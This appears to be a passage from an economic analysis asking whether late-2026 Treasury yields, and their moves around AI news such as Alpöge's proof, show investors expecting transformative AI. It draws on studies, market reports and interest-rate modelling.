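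Both studies find that yields fall around AI news, but neither establishes why. Policymakers disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects AI to raise the natural rate by increasing investment and reducing saving, while Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, argues that AI will hold down inflation and allow lower rates.

Companies' spending may be better evidence than share or bond prices. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and should spend about twice that in 2026. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. Their executives must therefore expect a lot of growth, but they could be wrong, and a data center can pay for itself without superintelligence.

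### Treasury yields in November 2026

The ten-year Treasury yield peaked above 5.25% in the autumn and had fallen back to 4.90% by early November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.90%, Erasing the Autumn Spike* (2026). It rose to 5.15% on 13 November and fell to 5.04% on the 19th, the day before Alpöge released his proof.

The yield fell 0.11 points the next day, which is about what Andrews and Farboodi found around model releases. Chow and his coauthors' argument predicts a rise if investors took the proof as a sign of superintelligence. But EconoTimes' *FXStreet Reports U.S. 10-Year Yield Below 5% Amid Global Selloff* (2026) reports that the yield was already down to 4.98% at 7:33 that morning in New York, as investors around the world sold shares and bought bonds. With share prices falling, investors had ample reason to buy Treasuries even without the proof.

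The drop didn't last, either, and by 2 December the yield was 5.07%, higher than before the proof. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026) reported that oil cost almost $96 a barrel and that traders expected at least three more Fed rate increases by the end of 2027. In MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear than the AI fallout* (2026), Joy Wiltermuth had described a similar reversal, in which yields tumbled in October as AI stocks sold off, then climbed in November because investors feared the Fed.

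AI can also raise yields without anyone expecting superintelligence. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*, large technology companies have issued more than $300 billion of bonds, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the effect is similar to increasing the supply of long-term Treasuries by more than 10%. When investors have more bonds to choose from, borrowers have to offer higher yields.

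The level of yields is slightly more informative than the daily changes. A yield of 5.04% includes compensation for inflation, which the interest-rate formula leaves out. If investors expect inflation of 2.5% a year over the next decade, the real yield is about 2.5%. That is a little above the yield on inflation-protected Treasuries in May, which *Wall Street is quietly betting on AI to beat inflation* (Etzioni, 2026) gives as roughly 2%.

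With the earlier assumptions, a real yield of 2.5% would fit an 8% chance of a growth boom that starts in seven years, or a 5% chance of extinction within ten. Neither number is very reliable, because both depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.5 instead of 1, the normal real yield without transformative AI is 3%, already more than investors were getting.

A 50% chance of the boom, however, would put the real yield at about 5.4% and the ordinary ten-year yield near 8%. Treasuries yielded far less than that in November, both before and after the proof. If the interest-rate argument is even roughly right, most bond investors did not expect explosive growth within a decade, either in November or in October, when the Nasdaq was at its record.
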